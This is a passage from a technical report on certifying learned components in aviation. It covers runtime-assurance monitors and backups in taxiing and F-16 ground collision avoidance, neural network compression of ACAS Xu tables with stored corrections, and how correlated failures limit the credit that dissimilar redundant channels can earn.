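A point therefore counts as covered if at least one monitor and at least one backup work there. Suppose a monitor that uses satellite positions works everywhere except beside the terminal, and a braking backup works everywhere except on ice. The system then covers ice-free taxiways away from the terminal. With several monitors and backups, the formula slightly overstates coverage, because it doesn't check whether the monitor that works at a point can trigger the backup that works there. Nagarajan and colleagues instead require a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup at every point.

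The formula for coverage includes the monitors and backups but not the learned function, so ASTM expects designers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This benefit is partial because a new network could trigger the backup more often, which would increase the aircraft's exposure to the backup's own risks.

ASTM only recommends, using "should", that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent frequent switching and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. In principle, an applicant could meet every mandatory requirement with a bad network and a backup that is nearly always in control. An authority would have good reason to make these recommendations mandatory for a learned component.

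### Taxiing and flight tests

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a taxiing demonstration on the principles of the 2017 edition. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that estimates the position of the centreline from camera images and so guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

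- The satellite monitor adds up velocity measurements over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when satellite data are missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the satellite monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when neither of the others is available.

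A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The Collins team generated the software for both from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

Adding a slow command to the basic pattern gives the backup more room, because a lower speed shortens the aircraft's predicted stopping distance. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become more certain, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data and helps determine when the system can recover from a temporary slow or halt command.

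The team deliberately trained networks badly to produce unsafe behaviour. One network was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a conference paper on the same application, fairly presents the demonstration as showing how the techniques could be used to ensure safe operation. Planted faults can show that the system detects a problem and brakes the aircraft, but not how often it would miss other faults or stop an aircraft whose network was right.

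Collins later applied the pattern to collision avoidance in a demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a design in which a neural planner and a conventional planner each propose a way to avoid the intruder, whose position arrives by radio broadcast. The runtime assurance software predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses whether each plan keeps them well clear of each other, and selects one. It can therefore reject a bad plan before the aircraft follows it, whereas the taxiing monitors react to a deviation that is already developing.

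The scenarios included various encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. Like the taxiing results, they show examples of interventions but do not establish failure rates.

A mathematical analysis of Boeing's collision avoidance network found a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. The network always turned away, as it should, when an intruder was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but it did not when an intruder approached at the minimum distance. A check on predicted paths could catch the network's unsafe plan, but only if the intruder flies roughly as predicted and the conventional plan still has enough room to work.

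More recent flight tests have used drones. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes drone tests of runtime assurance with neural network controllers trained by trial and reward to inspect a spacecraft. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests in which safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot, assessed risk in real time and could start a contingency action automatically or through the pilot. That autopilot was not a learned function, so the tests support the architecture more than its use with machine learning.

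*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* combines the two kinds of assurance for a camera-based network that guides a drone down a runway. He and Schumann extended their statistical analysis tools to help meet EASA's assurance objectives. In their approach, runtime monitoring adds to the other evidence and does not replace it.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

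The best-known example in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system. It leaves the pilot in control until an impact with the ground is imminent, then gives control to an autopilot that flies a recovery manoeuvre. The system returns control to the pilot when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM uses the system as its worked example and treats the pilot as the untrusted function, since even a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or incapacitated.

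The US Air Force has fielded ground collision avoidance on its F-16s and credits it with saving several pilots. Engineers have also adapted it for light aircraft and for large and small drones. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) cites work on the F-16 system as compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation.

The evidence is strong for this kind of hazard, because recoveries in service show that the monitor, switch and backup can work together at high speed with very little time to spare. But a list of saves leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, and an applicant would need to know about both to estimate the system's effect on safety. The hazard also suits the pattern unusually well. The terrain is fixed, so engineers can store it in a map, and the aircraft's flight path can be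 calculated using conventional measurements and physics.

### Assurance levels around the learned function

Fenn and colleagues, who include engineers from BAE Systems and NASA's Ames Research Center, examined what the pattern needs in order to fit existing certification practice. They call the monitor, switch and backup the wrapper. When a conventional function has to meet level A, current practice can allow the wrapper to carry level A while the complex function inside it needs only level C. For a learned function, the same allocation would have three conditions:

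1. The developers assure the learned function to at least level C. Nobody has already claimed the same reduction elsewhere, for example in the design of the wider system, because an applicant can take the credit only once.
2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

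Fenn and colleagues think isolating the monitor could satisfy the third condition, but they find it unclear whether a learned function can satisfy the other two.

The level C condition shows a gap between F3269 and the certification of large aeroplanes. ASTM defines a complex function as one that has not gone through any accepted assurance practices, and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to them. An applicant who relied only on runtime assurance for a level A function would still have to bring the network up to level C.

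The detection condition is hard to meet if the monitor must recognise every wrong output. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined on runway images caught only about half of the errors. A monitor that watches the aircraft has an easier job, because it can ignore wrong outputs that do no harm. In the taxiing example, it needs to detect every dangerous drift in time, whatever the cause. An applicant could argue that this satisfies the condition if every harmful failure produces a drift that the monitor can measure.

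#### Where to draw the boundary

The assurance levels also depend on where engineers draw the boundary of the complex function. Some of the conventional software around the model checks ranges and handles missing values, much as a monitor does, so putting the monitor inside the boundary with it may seem efficient.

Fenn and colleagues explain that this conflicts with the pattern because everything inside the boundary shares one assurance level. If the level is C, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the function it checks, which defeats its purpose. If the level is A, the developers have to assure the learned function to level A, which they were trying to avoid. If the boundary contains only the model, the monitor can have its own level, but some or all of the conventional processing has to meet that level too.

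A level A monitor inside the AI/ML constituent would by itself exceed EASA's initial limit on criticality, even if the model needed only level C. The applicant therefore has two reasons to keep the monitor outside, and should define the constituent's boundary before deciding where to put the checks.

#### What the monitor needs to know

A monitor may have to switch to the backup in conditions where the network performs badly, such as low light. Engineers identify these conditions by testing the network during development. Fenn and colleagues point out that this testing may be less rigorous than the monitor's level requires. A level A monitor could then run perfect code but use a brightness limit that came from level C testing. A limit such as "10 m from the centreline" avoids this problem because it comes from the width of the pavement.

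The wrapper can also become too complicated. With several monitors and backups, the switching logic may have to weigh uncertain information, and Fenn and colleagues warn that it might then need machine learning itself. In that case, assuring the wrapper would be at least as hard as assuring the original function. They are more optimistic when engineers can specify the logic precisely, because formal verification may then be feasible.

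### False switches, repeated switches and the backup's own hazards

A slow backup can cause false switches, as can an error in the monitor. Suppose a narrower taxiway has a limit of 3 m, and the designer sets one fixed trigger for drifts of up to 1 m/s. With the original backup, the trigger is at 1.8 m. If the backup took 4 s to stop the drift, the trigger would move to 0.8 m, and an aircraft that normally wanders a metre to either side would repeatedly lose its learned steering function with nothing wrong. A faster backup would reduce false switches more than a better monitor would here.

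Calculating the trigger from the current speed, as in the table above, also helps because a slow drift then needs less margin. However, this makes the threshold depend on another measurement. ASTM notes that thresholds that change may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin, which would offset some of the reduction.

Repeated switching, or chattering, happens when the conditions for leaving and restoring the learned function are too similar. If the backup returns control at 8.7 m from the centreline, a network that is still steering badly will soon take the aircraft back to 8.8 m and trigger another switch. Each switch can disturb the controls, and switching between two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable alone. A designer could reduce chattering by requiring the aircraft to stay within 5 m of the centreline, with almost no drift, for several seconds before the backup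 returns control.

But a good position does not show that the network has recovered, because the backup corrected the position. Collins therefore sensibly uses a separate check on the camera image. In the 2017 edition, ASTM also suggested that repeated use of a backup on one mission could indicate that the complex function was not performing properly. A system could respond by keeping the backup in control after the second or third switch.

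Even a backup that works as designed can cause harm. Stopping a taxiing aircraft keeps it on the pavement, but if it stops on a runway, another aircraft may be about to land there. Suppose the network would steer the aircraft off the pavement on 1 taxi in 1,000, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent 1% of those cases. That gives one excursion in 100,000 taxis. If false alarms also stop the aircraft on a runway on 1 taxi in 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops leads to a dangerous conflict, false alarms cause one dangerous conflict in 100,000 taxis, the same rate as excursions. Making the monitor more sensitive could then make taxiing less safe by causing more false alarms.

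An aircraft's backup often has no harmless option such as stopping. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a geofence, to avoid flying over a populated area. This is acceptable because the drone is operating over unpopulated ground, but over a city it could be the most dangerous action available.

Two protective functions can also conflict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a neural network autopilot for formation flight whose runtime assurance provides both collision avoidance and a geofence. Near the edge of the permitted area, a turn to avoid another aircraft could cross the geofence. ASTM requires a priority scheme when more than one backup is available, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. In a conflict like this, the designer has to decide in advance which limit matters more.

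The safety assessment should therefore treat a switch to the backup as an event with its own failure conditions. An applicant needs to know how often and where the backup will take over, and what else could be happening there. The frequency and location of takeovers depend on the learned function's error rate and the conditions in which it fails, so the applicant needs good evidence about the network even with a complete wrapper.

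### Why control limits are easier to monitor than perception

Distance from a centreline, height above terrain and bank angle are well suited to monitoring. Conventional sensors can measure them, and engineers can derive a numerical limit for each from the pavement, the terrain or the aircraft's structure. Engineers can also use physics to predict how quickly each one can change, and so calculate the recoverable set.

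Perception has no such limit. To check a network's report that a runway is empty, a monitor has to perceive the runway too. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar circularity in a design that adjusts its safety margin to the current situation, because determining the situation may itself be the perception problem. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks but the hardest application to verify, because of the networks' size and the difficulty of writing requirements. In the earlier presentation, Cofer asked more generally whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

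The taxiing demonstration avoids this problem by monitoring the consequence of the network's perception errors, which is how far the aircraft has moved from the centreline. This works because a wrong estimate makes the aircraft drift gradually, and other sensors can measure the drift while the aircraft can still stop. If the network instead had to detect vehicles on the taxiway and missed one, the aircraft's position, speed and heading would stay within limits until the collision. The recoverable set would depend on the position of a vehicle that the system did not know about.

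The backup is also harder to define. A control function can fall back on a known safe action, but a perception function supplies information, and the rest of the system may have nothing to use in its place. Fenn and colleagues examine two partial solutions from research on cars:

- The system replaces an uncertain value with a worst-case one. A car can assume that the road is slippery if its estimate of tyre grip is too uncertain. This requires a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently, and an uncertainty estimate that is high when the value is wrong.
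- The system enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object, by an amount that mathematically guarantees that the box contains the whole object. The guarantee covers objects that the network located imprecisely in the data used to set that amount. It does nothing for an object that the network missed, because there is no box to enlarge.

Neither solution transfers easily to the visual landing guidance system. No single runway position is the worst case in every situation, and if the network mistakes a taxiway beside the runway for the runway, a larger box would still guide the aircraft to the taxiway. The system can remove its guidance, but only after detecting that the guidance is wrong. Limits on bank angle, speed and rate of descent would not help with this error, because the aircraft could fly a normal approach along the false glide path, with zero measured deviation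 from it.

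## Safety nets around neural networks in collision avoidance

In collision avoidance, engineers already have a table with an approved answer for every situation the system handles, so they avoid the main difficulty of perception. They can compare a neural network with the table before flight and keep the table's answers wherever the network is wrong.

### The ACAS X tables

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which now warns airline crews of nearby aircraft but often raises false alerts. ACAS Xa issues instructions to pilots to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also command turns.

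The advisories come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of how an encounter may develop after each possible advisory. Engineers solve the model in advance and record the expected cost of every advisory in every state. In flight, about once a second, the system measures the state, looks it up and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. There are five advisories for turns: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

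These tables are large because every extra input multiplies their size. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a table with 41 distances to the other aircraft (the intruder), 39 bearings, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the two lose vertical separation. The table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. ACAS Xu needs five such tables for turns, one for each previous advisory. By comparison, a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory.

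### What goes wrong when a network replaces the table

A small network can learn to approximate the table. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes how researchers compressed a two-gigabyte table into 45 networks that take up 2.4 MB. Irfan, Julian and colleagues report that developers are exploring the same idea for small drones. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of networks, a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously between the table's points.

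The errors, however, are concentrated in the states where they matter most, those that call for a turn. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks against the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the right answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that called for a turn. Overall accuracy obscures this difference because the tables almost always give "clear of conflict" at long range. Close to the intruder, the costs in the tables change abruptly from one state to the next, which makes them hard to fit with a smooth function.

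Simulation can miss such errors. *Reluplex* notes that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove that a continuous network has no faults between the tested points. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the geometry and so affects the next one. They found the network version unsafe even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flew straight. However, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks for simpler systems inspired by ACAS X were safe, provided the aircraft manoeuvred within assumed limits.

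### The hybrid design of 2021

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the table itself as the requirement. They combined networks with a safety net that holds part of the original table:

1. Engineers train networks on the whole table.
2. They divide the space of possible encounters into boxes whose boundaries lie at the table's grid values.
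3. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives there and use verification tools to find which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The network passes if all of its possible advisories are on the table's list.
4. If the network fails, or the tools cannot settle the question, they store the table's entries for that box.
5. In flight, a check module looks for the current state among the stored boxes. If it finds the state there, the table answers. Otherwise the network does.

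The check is easier than Simplex switching because engineers found the faults before flight. It only has to recognise where those faults are, whereas Simplex switching has to detect a fault as it develops.

For step 3, the team first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates a range certain to contain all the network's outputs. The range may be too wide, so DeepPoly can return "yes" or "unknown" but never "no". This run took about 15 minutes. Slower, exact tools then took two to three days to check the remaining boxes.

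The proof covers every point in a box, including those between the table's entries, but it is weaker where the table's advice changes. If a box contains both "strong left" and "strong right", the network can give either answer anywhere inside it and still pass. About 13% of the boxes had more than one advisory, and they lie along the boundaries where the choice is hardest.

The team also simplified the problem by fixing both aircraft's speeds and setting the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. This left only distance, bearing and relative heading as variables, which gave 304,000 boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) later summarized the results, reporting that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. They needed 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks but only 162 kB and 39 kB for the stored extracts. The network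 sizes are hard to reconcile with the 2.4 MB reported for the original 45 networks, so they are a poor basis for judging the design's memory savings.

*CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a presentation by one of the design's developers, gives later results. The tools proved agreement in 84% to 94% of the 304,000 boxes, depending on the network. When the speeds could vary, there were about 36 million boxes, and the tools proved agreement in about 93% of them. That took 3 to 29 days for two of the networks and would have taken more than a year for the original ones.

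The share hardly changed, but a coverage of 93% would require much more memory in the larger problem than in the small one. Describing a three-dimensional box takes 24 bytes, so the unproved boxes in the small problem need roughly 0.4 to 1.2 MB. A five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes, and the larger problem has about 2.4 million unproved boxes, which need nearly 100 MB.

### Checking every grid point

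Christensen and colleagues at DLR replaced the formal proof with an exhaustive check. They ran the network at every point in the table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network's output was wrong.

The study used two open-source systems that imitate early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS gives turn advisories, and VCAS gives climb and descent advisories. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. Each network has three inputs and covers 53,792 points. VCAS uses nine networks with four inputs, each covering 4,053,465 points.

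The researchers trained and tested each network on the same data. This is reasonable here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, so the network only has to memorise, though it would be a serious mistake for the landing system. The researchers checked only whether the network's advisory matches the table's at each point. Unlike Bak and Tran, they did not examine whole encounters.

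To find the smallest combination of network and stored corrections, the team varied the number of layers from 2 to 7 and their width from 25 to 200 nodes, and tried three activation functions (the simple operation that each node applies to its input). They trained every version five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Training small networks to output only the winning advisory, rather than a score for each one, reduced the number of stored corrections at least tenfold. The final systems were as follows (1 MiB is about 1.05 MB):

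| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On a desktop processor, computing an answer took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, far less than the one second available. Avionics hardware would be slower, but the margin is large.

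Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs as a plain table. The HCAS total is almost a thousand times smaller, but this overstates the reduction because HCAS is a much smaller problem. They estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and they warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified system.

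### What the guarantee covers

The combined system matches the table at every grid point regardless of the network's quality, though a worse network needs a larger stored part. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exact match satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives by construction. LM-04 requires generalisation bounds, and they offer a gap of exactly zero instead of a statistical estimate. They also offer a check of every valid input to meet LM-10 and IMP-11, which cover verification against requirements.

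The argument is strong, but the error count is zero only when the network and its corrections are taken together. The VCAS networks alone are still wrong at about 814,000 points. LM-04 and LM-10 concern the trained model, so an applicant would need EASA to agree that the stored corrections count towards them. Otherwise the corrections would be safety risk mitigation for objectives that the network had only partly met. In proposed Issue 03, EASA splits LM-04 into a bound set before testing and one verified afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect the full check to satisfy the requirement for the verified bound, while the bound set before testing would still rely on theoretical bounds that are too loose for large networks.

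The guarantee also depends on rounding. A real encounter rarely falls on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. The HCAS grid has a point every 9° of bearing and no time values between 40 and 60 seconds. The original tables interpolate costs between neighbouring points, which can give a different advisory from the one at the nearest point. Damour's boxes cover these gaps but use the weaker test near boundaries. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for continuous inputs to future work.

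A network that matches the table also reproduces any errors in it. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that researchers had proposed for the networks, and four failed in at least one table. Some of these properties had passed on the few networks that earlier work examined. A failure does not prove the table unsafe, because the property may be wrong instead, but an applicant has to decide whether the table or the property is the requirement.

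EASA's initial limit on criticality would still apply even if the match were perfect, and Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

### The cost of frequent corrections

Because the system consults the stored entries before it runs the network, frequent corrections cost little time. They cost memory. A plain table can work out where an entry is from its position in the list, while a stored correction has to carry its own coordinates. The hybrid saves memory only if

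S + e · N · b < N · a

where S is the size of the networks, e is the share of points they get wrong, N is the number of points, b is the size of a stored correction and a is the size of an entry in the plain table.

In VCAS, a correction takes about 280 bytes as the researchers stored it. A plain table that holds only the winning advisory needs at most one byte per point. The networks would therefore have to be wrong on fewer than about 0.36% of points to save anything, and they are wrong on 2.23%. The number of grid points gives these sizes for the alternatives, except that the 20 MiB is Christensen and colleagues' own estimate:

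| What the system stores | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| A four-byte score for every advisory at every point | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Networks and corrections, as built | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Networks and corrections, with compact entries | 3.3 MiB | about 20 MiB |
| Winning advisory only, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Winning advisory only, two points per byte | 1.0 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

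Most of the reduction in size comes from discarding the scores, which does not require machine learning. A plain list of advisories is smaller than either system as built, and it is correct at every grid point without a safety net.

Boniol and colleagues reached a similar result on the much larger ACAS Xu tables. They used binary decision diagrams, which turn a table into a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge branches that lead to the same results. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. They report that networks with a safety net need at least 65 MB. On four embedded computers, the diagrams were also 25 to 70 times faster on average than the networks alone.

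A network could still be worth using, but each of its possible advantages weakens the safety net. It could give better answers between grid points, but rounding every input to the nearest point removes that advantage. It could also supply the scores that ACAS Xu combines when several intruders are nearby. The decision diagrams store no scores, so they handle only one intruder, and the 2026 networks have the same limit because they were trained on the winning advisory. A network that does output scores could match every advisory for a single intruder and still have scores wrong enough to cause a bad choice when they are combined, so an applicant would have to check the scores as well.

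The remaining option is to train a network that improves on the table. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes training a network on the original problem, with more kinds of information and several aircraft, instead of compressing the standard table. Such a network would sometimes disagree with the table because its choice was better, so disagreement with the table would no longer identify the network's errors.

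### Whether the landing system meets the same conditions

Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation", because the network replaces something whose correct outputs engineers already know. The safety net works when the inputs are few enough to cover completely, a trusted reference exists for each input, and the aircraft can recognise, with little computation, the inputs on which the network fails. The visual landing guidance system does not fully meet any of these conditions.

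A vision-based landing network takes an image as input, and even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions. Most look like noise, but nobody can list the ones that look like runways. Engineers could instead test the network on a grid of aircraft positions and orientations. With 40 values for each of the six quantities, the grid would need about 4 billion images, and each would show only one combination of weather, light and runway surface. A correct result at one grid point would therefore be weak evidence that the network could handle the same view an hour later.

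Formal proof leaves some uncertainty about how a neural network will behave. Each of the original ACAS Xu networks has 300 hidden nodes, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand nodes. Durand and colleagues add that most tools check small changes to individual pixels, which can represent sensor noise but not a change in brightness or scale. Inspecting the network cannot replace formal proof either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) regards a full account of how a deep network reaches its decisions as currently unachievable.

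Engineers have a trusted reference for some images. A simulator provides the runway's exact position, and people can mark the runway's corners in photographs from test flights. Engineers can use both to measure the network's errors before approval, but neither provides an answer for a new image in flight. A conventional program that could find the runway in every image would be a complete reference, but it would also make the network unnecessary. Satellite navigation is useful for comparison but does not cover every input.

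The check fails for the same reason as the grid. A list of images on which the network went wrong is of little use in flight, because the camera will almost certainly never produce the same image again. The system would have to decide whether a new image is similar enough to a known failure, a problem the runtime monitors solved only partly. Even recognising an input outside the ODD is harder, because a landing system has to detect haze or an unfamiliar runway marking from the image, whereas HCAS can compare three numbers with their limits.

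One step of the landing system, calculating the aircraft's position from the four runway corners, does resemble collision avoidance because it takes only a few numbers as input, but conventional software already handles it.

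## Dissimilarity, independence and the credit a second channel earns

No table of correct answers exists for camera images, so the landing system's protection has to come from a second channel that can itself be wrong. That channel might be a monitor, a conventional backup or another network. The safety it adds depends on how often both channels are wrong on the same approach.

### Different channels can fail together

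Suppose one company trains the landing network, and another company, with its own engineers and a different network design, trains a second network to check it. Three properties matter here:

- Dissimilarity concerns the design. Two channels are dissimilar if they differ in their algorithms, data or sensors.
- Independence of development concerns the people and the process. The two companies share no engineers and do not see each other's work.
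- Independence of failure concerns behaviour. If one network is wrong about an image, the probability that the other is wrong stays the same.

Networks that two companies develop independently, with dissimilar designs, may still fail together. If neither company has images of low-sun landings, a low sun could make both networks misplace the runway. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one condition or error defeats two or more channels at once.

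Regulators require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, but one design error repeated in every channel could cause one. Specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities spent just over three years, until April 2025, agreeing how to assess such errors in the critical systems of large aeroplanes. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* advises applicants to aim each difference between channels at a particular weakness. For example, using two compilers protects against an error in one compiler but not against a mistake in the source code or the requirements.

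The team wrote about conventional systems, but the same reasoning applies to the landing system:

| What differs between the channels | What the difference can protect against | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | A bug in one training program | Images, labels, network design, camera |
| Network design | A weakness of one design | Images, labels, camera |
| Training images and the people who label them | Gaps and labelling errors in one set | Camera, and any gap that both sets have |
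| Sensor, such as satellite navigation instead of a camera | Glare, dirt on the lens, a taxiway that looks like a runway | Runway database, power supply, requirements |

The team accepts two functions as independent only if their intended behaviour differs. Writing the same requirement in two ways is not enough. It recommends giving the alternative function simpler behaviour and fewer sensors. It also wants applicants to describe which errors the differences cover and which they don't, without expressing the coverage as a percentage.

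It accepts that full protection may be impractical for something as complex as a fly-by-wire control system. In that case, the applicant has to reduce the exposure as far as practical and justify what remains. Careful development is still necessary to limit the number of errors, and dissimilar channels reduce the harm from those that remain.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same requirements, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Its advocates assumed that versions developed independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

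Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program that processes simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

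Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

Programmers working separately still wrote versions that failed on the same cases. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

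The published counts also show that a second version helped. On average, a single version failed on about 702 cases in a million, while a pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, but independent failures would have given one of more than 1,900-fold.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one version. Some programmers considered only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four other programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which loses precision in borderline cases. This made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight cases. How often the versions failed together therefore depended on the rest of each program as well as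 on the shared mistake, so it would have been hard to predict by inspecting the designs.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Some advocates of the technique disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

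Cost was another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the method again. Cheaper versions can still share mistakes, and versions from the same language model could share many.

### Why some inputs are hard for every version

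Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail too.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a version from a given development process fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions from that process both fail with probability

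p² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than p² predicts. In Knight and Leveson's data, unequal difficulty accounts for about 97% of the joint failures of an average pair.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the later formula for channels A and B that developers build in different ways:

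p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both channels, zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Dissimilarity improves reliability to the extent that it lowers the covariance.

An applicant usually doesn't know the covariance. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. Confirming that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million trials takes as many trials as confirming the same failure rate for one channel.

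### A worked example with a model and a monitor

Suppose 99% of the landing system's approaches take place in ordinary conditions and 1% in difficult ones, such as a low sun. Within each condition, assume that the model's errors and the monitor's misses are independent:

| | Ordinary conditions | Difficult conditions | Average over all approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 99% | 1% | |
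| Probability that the model errs | 0.0001 | 0.0901 | 0.001 |
| Probability that the monitor would miss an error | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00599 |
| Probability of an undetected error | 0.0000001 | 0.04505 | 0.00045 |

An applicant who knows only the two averages might multiply them:

0.001 × 0.00599 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶

This predicts an undetected error on about 1 approach in 167,000. The correct calculation multiplies the figures within each condition first and then combines the results:

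0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.0901 × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁴

The true rate is about 1 approach in 2,200, which is 75 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the difficult approaches, where the model makes 90% of its errors and the monitor misses half of them.

The monitor therefore misses about 45% of the model's actual errors, even though its average miss rate is 0.6%. Developers would measure close to 0.6% if they planted artificial errors in randomly chosen approaches. If they tested the monitor on the model's own errors, they would measure about 45%, and multiplying that figure by the model's error rate gives the correct rate of undetected errors. A detection rate from planted errors is thus a poor basis for credit unless developers plant the errors where the model tends to fail.

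In this example, improving the monitor is worthwhile mainly in difficult conditions. If it caught every error in ordinary conditions but still missed half in difficult ones, the total would barely change. If the applicant instead used a monitor with a different sensor, which missed 1 error in 1,000 in both conditions, the rate of undetected errors would fall to 1 in a million. The model would still perform badly in a low sun, but the monitor's miss rate would stay the same, so the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would be correct.

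### Separately trained networks

Knight and Leveson studied human-written programs. Direct measurements of whether separately trained aviation networks fail on the same inputs are harder to find, but some results on collision avoidance and runway detection suggest that shared difficulty matters for them too.

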